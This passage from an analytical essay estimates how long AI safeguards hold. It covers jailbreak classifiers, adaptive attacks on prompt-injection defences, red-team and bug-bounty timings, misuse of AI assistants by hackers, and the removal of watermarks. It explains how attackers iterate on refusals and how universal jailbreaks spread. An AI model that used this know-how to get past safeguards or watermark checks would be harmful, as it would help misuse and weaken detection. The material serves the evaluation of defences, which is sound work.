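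The sample is also skewed, because it contains only hackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and more careful ones may use better methods. Talos does not report what share of all harmful requests the models refused. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, based on logs from an attack on Mexican government bodies, describes a more persistent effort, with repeated jailbreak attempts and much rewording. daily.dev, summarising a news report on what appears to be the same campaign, says that the attackers got past the safeguards of two commercial models within 40 minutes. The difference in effort between these attackers and the hackers in the Talos study makes sense if attackers work only as hard as they need to in order to get past a safeguard. Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. If those models' safeguards had seriously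 hindered them, more would presumably have moved to uncensored models.

### What lengthens or shortens the window

The length of the window depends first on what attackers have to learn. The IRA fooled the army's computerised vehicle checks by copying the details of respectable people's cars, which it could do without knowing how the computers worked. Its members had a much harder time when their bombs stopped going off as planned. They had no practical way to find out why, so they changed one thing after another to see what worked. They eventually succeeded, but RAND, drawing on a former IRA member's memoir, says that it took a good deal of time and effort, without saying how much.

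Those bombs were hard to fix because their makers learned little when one failed to explode. The cause could be a jammer, a faulty part or a mistake in assembly. A user learns much more from a model's refusal, which shows at once that the attempt failed and often includes an explanation. The bulk mailer learned from the model's objection exactly which claim was missing. Explanations make trial and error much faster, but they also help honest users, who would lose that help if a developer removed them.

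Attackers also probe defences on purpose. The IRA sent well-known members into an area to see how the security forces would react, and it learned about police methods from the trials of captured members. Someone misusing an AI model can probe it in private at any hour, at least until the operator bans the account.

What an attacker loses with each failed try matters as much as the feedback. If it takes 50 tries to find a way round a defence, an attacker who loses a week with each failure needs almost a year, while one who loses a minute needs less than an hour. For the IRA, a failed operation could mean lost weapons and arrests, whereas an anonymous user of an AI model loses almost nothing when a request is refused.

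Some methods harm the attacker even when they work. The Tamil Tigers could have used larger bombs to overcome the barriers around important buildings. According to RAND, they held back because heavy civilian casualties would have damaged their fundraising and reputation abroad. A lone person misusing AI doesn't face this constraint because they have no supporters to lose.

Adversaries who have learned nothing themselves can still get past a safeguard by copying others. RAND found the simplest tricks in every case it studied, and notes that anyone could write them down and send them over the internet. More complicated methods were harder to pass on. Splinter groups that drew some of their members from the IRA went back to simpler weapons because they could not use its more advanced ones successfully. Other methods worked only against a particular opponent. The Tamil Tigers used satellite phones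 because Sri Lanka's government could not intercept them, but the phones would have been a poor choice against the United States.

A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so people can copy it perfectly for free and use it without any skill. But it may fail on another company's model, or on the same model after an update. Claims of permission spread even more easily, because most people could think of one without help.

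Finally, a defence delays adversaries for less time if their old methods still work. The IRA responded to jamming by going back to setting off bombs by wire, as Iraqi bombers later did. It already knew how to do this, so it had little to invent. Attackers could likewise return to earlier jailbreaks if an AI developer trains a new classifier only on the latest ones.

### A simple model of the window

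Suppose that a defence's window of effectiveness lasts W days, and that the defender then needs R days to repair the defence. If this cycle repeats, the defence works for W days out of every W + R, so

protected share of time = W / (W + R)

With W at 30 and R at 10, the share is 75%. Doubling W to 60 raises it to 86%, and halving R to 5 has the same effect, because the share depends only on the ratio of W to R. A developer who can't build a stronger safeguard may therefore do as well by repairing the existing one faster.

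R begins when the defence fails, which may be long before the defender notices. If a jailbreak goes undetected for 20 days and the repair takes another 10, R is 30 and the protected share drops to 50%. For downloaded open-weight models, R never ends, so the share shrinks towards zero.

Two defences can be effective for the same share of the time but leave gaps of very different lengths. A defence that holds for thirty days and takes ten to repair is effective 75% of the time, and so is one that holds for three days and takes one to repair. A misuser who needs five days in a row without a working safeguard could finish during a ten-day gap but not a one-day gap.

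Attackers may also concentrate their activity in the periods when a defense isn't working. Researchers have found that attacks tend to cluster in several conflicts, including the IRA's bombing campaign. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) mentions one explanation, which is that attackers benefit from striking as often as possible before a window of opportunity closes. If people who misuse AI behave the same way, a safeguard that works 75% of the time will stop less than 75% of the misuse.

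W depends heavily on how many people are trying. Suppose one attacker working alone would need 300 days on average, with the same small chance of success each day. Ten independent attackers together have about ten times that daily chance, so the first succeeds after about 30 days on average. With 100 attackers, it takes about three days. The table assumes that the method then spreads to everyone at once.

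| Independent attackers | Average days to the first break | Protected share if repair takes 10 days | Protected share if repair takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 30 | 75% | 97% |
| 100 | 3 | 23% | 75% |

If attackers didn't copy each other, the first break would do much less damage. After 30 days, each attacker working alone would still have only about a one in ten chance of having got through, so the defence would still stop most of them. If the first successful attacker publishes the method, the defence stops working against everyone. But successful attackers don't always publish, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has a good reason to keep it quiet, because publicity leads to a repair. The defence then keeps working against other people, while that criminal may be able to use the jailbreak for a very long time before it is fixed.

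The model overstates how much extra attackers speed up the first break, for two reasons. Attackers who all try the same ideas are not independent, so 100 of them may be only as effective as 20 independent ones. And if every workaround takes at least 20 days of work, adding people won't bring the first break below 20 days unless they can divide the work.

### Do attackers speed up with practice?

The model also assumes that attackers never improve. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, tried to measure how fast insurgents do. For each province of Afghanistan and Iraq they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and then measured the intervals between those days. The intervals roughly followed a progress curve, a formula that researchers had long used to describe how factories and surgical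 teams speed up with practice:

τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.7, the tenth is about 20 days and the hundredth about four. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same, and if b is negative, the attacks become rarer.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race. The insurgents' lead over the military goes up and down like the running score in a coin-tossing game, where the typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses. If the frequency of fatal days is proportional to the lead, b should be about 0.5. b would be 1 if the military never responded and close to 0 if it matched every insurgent move. The values for actual provinces were spread around 0.5.

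In a July 2011 article in *Science*, Johnson and colleagues extended the analysis to terrorist groups around the world. They also reported that insurgents pulled ahead more slowly with roadside bombs than with other attacks. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the team took this as a sign that the military adapted better to bombs than to other threats.

The team also claimed that the first interval could predict the later ones, because provinces with a longer first interval tended to have a higher b. Their fitted line gives b = 0.57 for a first interval of 100 days, which would make the tenth interval about 27 days. Some of this relationship is probably unavoidable. The data cannot show an interval shorter than one day, so intervals can shrink much more in a province where they start long.

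Political scientists had other objections. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that the study covered about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, when the military knew of at least 21,000 bombs, and about 1,200 in Iraq out of some 86,000. It also objects that the study ignored civilians, whose support the two sides were fighting over, and dismissed rival explanations based on little more than a visual check of some charts. Johnson and colleagues had left out non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day and so produced no interesting curve. That is a fair reason, but it means the curve describes only a small and unusual part of the bombing.

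The pattern did not last either. The appendix to *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* reports that intervals in Iraq grew longer after about the time of the surge, giving negative values of b. Team member Brian Tivnan said in Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution* that the researchers "stop short of identifying what the causes and effects are".

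The most damaging criticism is that the same curve can appear when nobody learns anything. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) studied 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008. The median delay before the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. In a later revision of the paper, they argued against Johnson's explanation and attributed the speed-up to the groups' growth. If a cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, a group with ten cells strikes every ten days on average, even though each cell is no faster than when the group had only one. If every attack brings in enough recruits for one more cell, the intervals follow a progress curve with b close to 1, and they estimated b at 1.0 from the data.

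Their data supports this in two ways. Larger groups had shorter delays, and experienced groups' attacks were no deadlier than beginners', although one might expect them to be if practice had made the groups more skilful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only groups that survived long enough contributed to the later delays, and fast groups may have been more likely to survive. But it is enough to show that a progress curve alone cannot prove that attackers are learning.

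Even if learning did produce the curve, it would measure the pace of attacks, not how long a defence lasts. Insurgents can kill more often with old methods while every new defence holds, because there are more insurgents or more soldiers to target. If they lose most of their members, they might attack less often yet still beat each defence within a week. Similarly, a rise in reported jailbreaks could mean that safeguards are failing faster, or only that more people are trying.

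Clauset and Gleditsch thought the number of people would always limit the number of attacks, because someone has to plan each one. They expected this to apply even to cyberattacks, unless general artificial intelligence advanced. Such advances are now loosening the limit. In two long sessions in the Talos logs, an AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for a single Chinese-speaking operator, who mostly supplied goals and the occasional hint. One person can now run many attempts in parallel, so a safeguard may have to withstand far more attackers than there are people behind them.

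## How long refusals, filters and misuse classifiers hold

Most safeguards researchers have proposed for language models failed at the first serious attempt to break them. The classifiers AI companies run on the models they host have done better, especially against requests about biological weapons. Skilled testers have still broken nearly all of these classifiers, usually after a few hours to a few weeks of work.

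### Defences from research papers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues beat most of 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences were of four kinds. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around it, and some plant a hidden check to detect tampering. None of the four kinds held up. Two defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Its developers had published it in July 2025, so their figure stood for about three months.

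Filters did only slightly better. Adaptive attacks beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

Results for MELON, one of the hidden checks, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about its design and 95% of the time when they knew the full design.

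The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it. But a public AI service also has to withstand the best of its many attackers.

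Researchers had seen this before with image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture. For about a decade, teams published defences at leading conferences, and other teams regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks.

These results are a poor guide to how long a large AI company's safeguards last. Nasr and colleagues used prompt injection to test ten of the 12 defences. In this kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while working for somebody else. Only two of the defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, although both failed at least 96% of the time. Most of the filters were small models, and the automated attack received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because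 they stop unsophisticated attackers. Judging by the chat logs that Cisco Talos studied, many real misusers are unsophisticated.

### How a misuse classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds classifiers for its Claude models. The process starts with a list of written rules, called a constitution. The rules name kinds of content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the rules on what to allow, a classifier tends to block harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

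A classifier learns from examples rather than from the rules themselves, so the developers next produce examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests of every kind on the two lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate and reword these examples or disguise them with known jailbreaking techniques, and another model invents new attacks. The developers also add many harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

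They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the examples. The output classifier runs while the main model is writing its answer. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. In one version of the design, the system stops the answer as soon as

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ) > θ

where sₜ is the estimate after token t and θ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A single high estimate is enough to stop the answer. The system has to act quickly, because it can't take back words that the user has already read. During one test, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 further tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one of them briefly seemed to have found a universal jailbreak as a result.

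For a given classifier, lowering the threshold θ means missing fewer harmful answers but blocking more honest users, and raising it does the opposite. Better training data or a larger classifier can reduce both kinds of error together.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports the results in the system card that describes GPT-6 Astra's safety tests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 99% of the benign ones. The newer Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. The share of harmful requests that got through therefore fell by half, from about 34% to 17%, while the share of benign requests refused rose almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%. The two models differ in more than their thresholds, but letting fewer harmful requests through usually means refusing more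 benign ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people, because nearly all users are honest. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless exchanges, the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for one of their systems, it interrupts 38,000 harmless exchanges to stop 95 harmful ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would interrupt 5,000.

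False alarms also limit how long a safeguard lasts. A developer can often block a new jailbreak by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this causes more false alarms, and paying customers will tolerate only so many.

### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to an unguarded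 model's.

That early version refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained another version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on automated jailbreaks that they had kept out of its training. It refused more than 95% of them. The same model without classifiers refused only 14%, which suggests that refusal training alone achieved little at the time. The new version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

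The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems. The 2025 results showed that one classifier could withstand a long attack by people and another was practical enough to use, but not that a single classifier could do both.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing both together. The team first took the 2025 design, which has separate input and output classifiers, and set its thresholds to refuse only about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. Bounty hunters then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. The team tested two newer designs in the same way.

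| Design | High-risk attacks found | Queries sent | Attacks per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty hunters | Computing cost (2025 design = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
| One classifier that checks each answer together with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours | About 1.5 |
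| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | None | About 0.3 |

The 2025 design did worse here than its early version did in the first bounty. The most likely reason is the blocking threshold, since the early version blocked a lot of harmless traffic and the 2025 design blocked very little. But the classifiers, questions and testers also changed, so the comparison is rough.

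The newer designs let through about half as many high-risk attacks per query. With so few attacks, this could partly be luck. If the first two designs were equally strong, a gap at least as wide as the one between them would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The times to a universal jailbreak are also uncertain, because testers reported their own hours and the 27-hour average covers only the four attacks that worked, not the time spent by testers who failed. The standard for a universal jailbreak may also have changed. The five in the table gave answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. For the design that uses the least compute, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no jailbreak gave answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's, which may be harder to achieve.

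Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses the least compute, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

The low cost comes from not running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the better one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so

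cost = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

where 1 is the cost of running the better classifier on every exchange. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the saving. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because a flagged exchange goes to a second check and the user notices nothing unless that check fails too.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, which takes almost no extra compute because it reads internal activity that the main model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on its average score over several consecutive tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. They also found that probes and separate classifiers tend to detect different things, so the two together are stronger than either alone.

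This version uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the table. If the 23.7% from 2025 is a fair baseline, it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. When the team ran it alongside live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. This is the best published result for any misuse classifier, and unlike in earlier results, the low rate of false alarms and the long human test are for the same system. However, the company that built the system reported both figures, and they cover only weapons of mass destruction.

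A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the 2025 design and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. An attacker without expert knowledge could not tell which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might do less damage, and some later ones did almost none.

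### The AI Security Institute's timings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several companies' safeguards, usually before public release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* details the 40-fold rise in the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both jailbreaks worked on a large share of the harmful requests.

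The tester broke the first model in ten minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Public methods no longer worked on the second model, so the tester had to invent a new attack, which took seven hours. The second model was clearly better defended, but seven hours is only the time to the first break, and is little guide to how long the safeguard would hold once the new attack had spread.

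The 40-fold rise also does not show how well safeguards hold for most other uses of the same models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took his team about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI found such a gap within a single model. Developers often build a classifier for one category of harm, and it does not cover the others. Strict blocking is also easier for topics such as biological weapons, where it inconveniences few honest users.

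AISI found almost no tendency for more capable models to resist jailbreaks better, even though they should be better at recognising a trick. When it compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards. A new model may therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, particularly if its classifiers are too weak to understand everything the main model can.

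In 2026 AISI turned to testing safeguards against cyberattacks. Its team developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts on its own. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version held, because the system it received had a configuration problem.

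In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

All these times come from unusually well-informed attackers. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes, and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and could have individual safeguards switched off to study the others separately. Testing with this much access follows Kerckhoffs's principle and finds weaknesses quickly. An outsider of equal skill but without that access would probably need much longer than six or seven hours. Nobody has published how long the same team takes with and without such access, so the size of the difference is unknown.

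### Claims against the models of 2026

People often announce jailbreaks of new models, and developers announce that they have fixed them. Both kinds of announcement are weak evidence unless someone has tested a range of requests and checked whether the answers were useful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards over several rounds. OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. With the jailbreaks, the model seemed to do about as well on public hacking tests as it did without them, which makes them more serious than the attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's correct answers by a third or more.

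OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported by the July 2026 launch, but this claim rests only on the company's announcement. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

AISI's result is compatible with FAR.AI's test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood attack while two competitors were broken cheaply. FAR.AI had a limited budget, while AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol may well be fairly easy to break with this inside information but hard to break without it.

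OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, suggests that its classifiers and monitors stopped attacks that the model's refusal training let through. With blocking by the classifiers and monitors switched off, the best jailbreak found let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. Refusal training therefore had practically no effect on this attack. With blocking switched on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI adjusted its safeguards, it succeeded on none, though that result applies only to this attack and not to new ones.

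On deliberately difficult examples, these monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the computer security ones. This fits AISI's finding that safeguards against biological misuse are usually the strongest.

OpenAI argues that missing some harmful requests is tolerable, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attack that needed 50 in a row would succeed only 0.5% of the time. But an attacker can retry a failed step, so the real chance is higher unless the company bans the account first. A universal jailbreak removes most of the protection, because once it works for one step it will probably work for the next. This is why AISI and the companies focus on universal jailbreaks more than on single harmful answers.

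The evidence against Claude Fable 5 is much weaker. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi briefly mentions a jailbreak of Fable for cyber work and thinks it probably was not a practical problem. The remark does not show how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on, or whether the answers would have helped an attacker. The model's resistance in FAR.AI's test is better evidence, and it favors the model.

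With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to strengthen refusal training itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a larger gain in biology, where Astra withstood 98.2% of jailbreaks in the most severe category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol had given safe responses to 94.3% of severe biological requests, so its training had worked well on most requests but rarely held against a determined user.

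The improvement is real, but it was measured on a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive tests of Astra gave mixed results. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see how different layers of the safeguards responded to each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attack programs, and the company says it has since taken steps against them. The system card's section on jailbreak testing describes no test by AISI, which had broken the safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

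Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that the added safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to computer security. OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. This lets the company be strict with those accounts without blocking everyone else as often, as long as it can tell which accounts are risky.

### What a test that finds no break can show

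Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An experiment can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly such a failure suggests that the defence is robust depends on who tried to break it, for how long, and with what information.

A simple calculation gives the most that a number of hours can show. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in H hours is

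P(no break) = e^(−λH)

This chance falls to 5% when λ = 3/H. So if nobody finds a break in 1,700 hours, as happened with Anthropic's final design, we can be fairly confident that similar testers would find fewer than one every 570 hours or so. That is much better than the 27 hours of the 2025 design. But 14 people working full time would put in 570 hours in about a week, and a popular AI service may have far more people than that trying to break it.

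The calculation also assumes that the next attackers will be like the last ones, and they often aren't. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage design, but outside experts with automated tools did. FAR.AI did not break GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI did repeatedly. The private companies found no serious jailbreak in Astra, while OpenAI's own staff and programs found at least some that worked. In each case the people who succeeded had better tools, more information or both. A team's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger team would find, though it is much better evidence if the team had full access to the design than if it was working from outside.

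A test in which nobody breaks the classifier is most useful for comparing designs. If the same people spend the same time attacking two classifiers and break only one, the other is probably stronger, even though nobody knows how long it would last in use. Thousands of hours of failed attempts also show that a casual user is very unlikely to get past the classifier with the first excuse that comes to mind, as the hackers in the Talos logs did with other safeguards.

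Testers can also get harmful answers without finding a universal jailbreak. In the first Anthropic bounty, they got some partial answers and detailed answers to up to six of the ten questions. A novice who needs help with every stage of making a weapon would still lack help with several, but an expert stuck on a single step may need only one answer. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would record the safeguard as having held in both cases.

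## How long watermarks hold

A watermark has to keep working after its developer loses control of the text or image that carries it, unlike a misuse classifier. Tools to remove the best-known visible mark of 2025 appeared within days. Hidden marks survive copying and light editing much better, but skilled people have removed several of them, and there is a mathematical argument that none can withstand a determined attacker.

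### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" are both natural next words. Normally a random number determines which one the model picks. A watermarking system uses a secret key instead, so that anyone with the key can later check whether the choices follow its pattern.

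In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known watermarking scheme that favours some tokens over others. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes how it works. At each step, the system picks a seemingly random set of tokens from the vocabulary and raises the score of each by a fixed amount. Favoured tokens then appear more often, though the system can still choose a much better token outside the set. The set depends on the preceding text and changes at every step, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

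The detector works out the same lists again and counts how many favoured tokens the text contains. It then computes a score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives as

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that the system favours at each step, and G the number of favoured tokens found. Chance alone would produce about γT of them, and the bottom of the fraction is the typical size of chance variation around that number.

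With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 favoured tokens, give or take six. If the detector finds 80, z is about 4.9, and on the usual bell curve about one unmarked text in two million would score that high by chance. If it finds 60, z is about 1.6, and roughly one unmarked text in 20 would score as high.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false alarms than expected. For example, an exact calculation puts the chance of finding 80 favoured tokens in 200 without a watermark at about one in 450,000, even if every token is independent of the others. That is still strong evidence of a watermark, but the chance is more than four times what the bell curve gives.

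The more texts someone checks, the higher z should be before they act on it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) notes that professors who routinely test hundreds or thousands of essays need a very low rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 1.6, they would wrongly accuse about 500 of every 10,000 honest students. With a threshold of 4, they would wrongly accuse fewer than one, but would miss far more watermarked texts that someone has edited.

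### Why short and edited texts are harder to recognise

Editing lowers z because the replacement tokens are favoured only as often as expected by chance. If someone replaces half the tokens in the text that had 80 favoured ones, the surviving half has 40 and the new half about 25, or about 65 in total.

| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 200 | 80 | 4.9 |
| Half the tokens replaced | 200 | 65 | 2.4 |
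| Unedited but short | 50 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Long, with half the tokens replaced | 800 | 260 | 4.9 |

A text that loses half its marked words needs to be four times as long to reach the same z, because z grows only with the square root of length. Real edits tend to weaken the watermark more than the table suggests, because the detector uses the preceding words to work out which tokens were favoured, so changing one word can also spoil the test on the next few.

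Google marks the output of its Gemini chatbot with a different method, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. At each step, the system draws a set of candidate tokens in the normal way, so likely tokens may appear several times. In each round, it uses the key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a new score of 0 or 1. Candidates are paired, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores over the whole text, and the average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

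The tournament leaves a clear mark only where more than one word is reasonably likely. Suppose a single round compares two draws. If two words are equally likely, the winner has a score of 1 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If one word has a 99% probability, both draws are nearly always that word, and the figure falls to 50.5%. This is why, as Anthropic explains, factual passages and computer code carry a weaker mark than other writing. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words. Text watermarks could therefore weaken as models improve, even without any attacks.

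To check that the mark did not make Gemini worse, Google sent a random share of requests to a marked version and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, well within what chance could produce. These ratings measured only whether users liked the answers, so the size of the sample is not evidence that the mark lasts. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits weaken the mark, especially when another language model paraphrases the text, although such paraphrasing usually changes the text a good deal.

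Anthropic has since adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. The company expects the mark to usually survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. It adds that people could reasonably dispute whether such a rewrite is still AI-generated. That argument applies to the wording, but a teacher may care more about who did the thinking.

### Marks in images and video, and signed metadata

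A hidden image mark consists of many small changes to the picture that together encode a message. The detector decodes a message from the picture and checks how closely it matches the expected one. The match need not be exact, so a good mark can survive compression or cropping. Some image generators build the mark in as they create the picture, although Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) says that text systems add the mark during writing and image systems add it afterwards. Because video is a series of images, a system can mark its frames in much the same way. Google extended SynthID to video in 2024, as Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced.

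Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records which system made it. The developer signs the note cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. Many companies use an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers use too. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can easily remove the note. Text copied from a chat window has no file to attach a note to.

### Removal in practice

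OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and put a small cartoon cloud on every video. About a week later, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported half a dozen websites that would remove it. Its reporters tried three, and each removed the mark in seconds. The mark was therefore effective for about a week at most. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, said that removal tools for earlier generators had appeared within hours of release.

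A visible logo is the easiest kind of mark to attack, because anyone can see where it is and whether it has gone. Sora 2 videos also carried signed metadata, and OpenAI kept search tools that could match a video to the company's records. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told 404 Media that she had seen tools that defeated the metadata as well. Someone removing watermarks can't get at OpenAI's records, but neither can someone who comes across the video on social media. An AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train had no visible mark and drew almost five million likes on TikTok.

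Hidden marks are harder to remove, but the "Erasing the Invisible" contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference, showed that many can be removed. Entrants had to erase the marks from images while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that entrants in one track knew the watermarking method but not its settings, while those in the other knew nothing about it. A mark counted as surviving if the detector still found it at a threshold that only one in 1,000 unmarked images would pass.

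*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that placed fifth out of 65 in a contest removed the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. The four teams above it presumably did about as well, so success did not depend on one exceptional group. But StegaStamp, the method this team defeated, dates from 2020, and newer marks may be stronger. The contest measured how often removal succeeded, not how much working time it took.

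A developer cannot strengthen the watermark on an image that people already have, just as it cannot strengthen the safeguards on an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A watermark added in 2026 must therefore withstand the removal tools of 2030 if anyone still wants to check the image then.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

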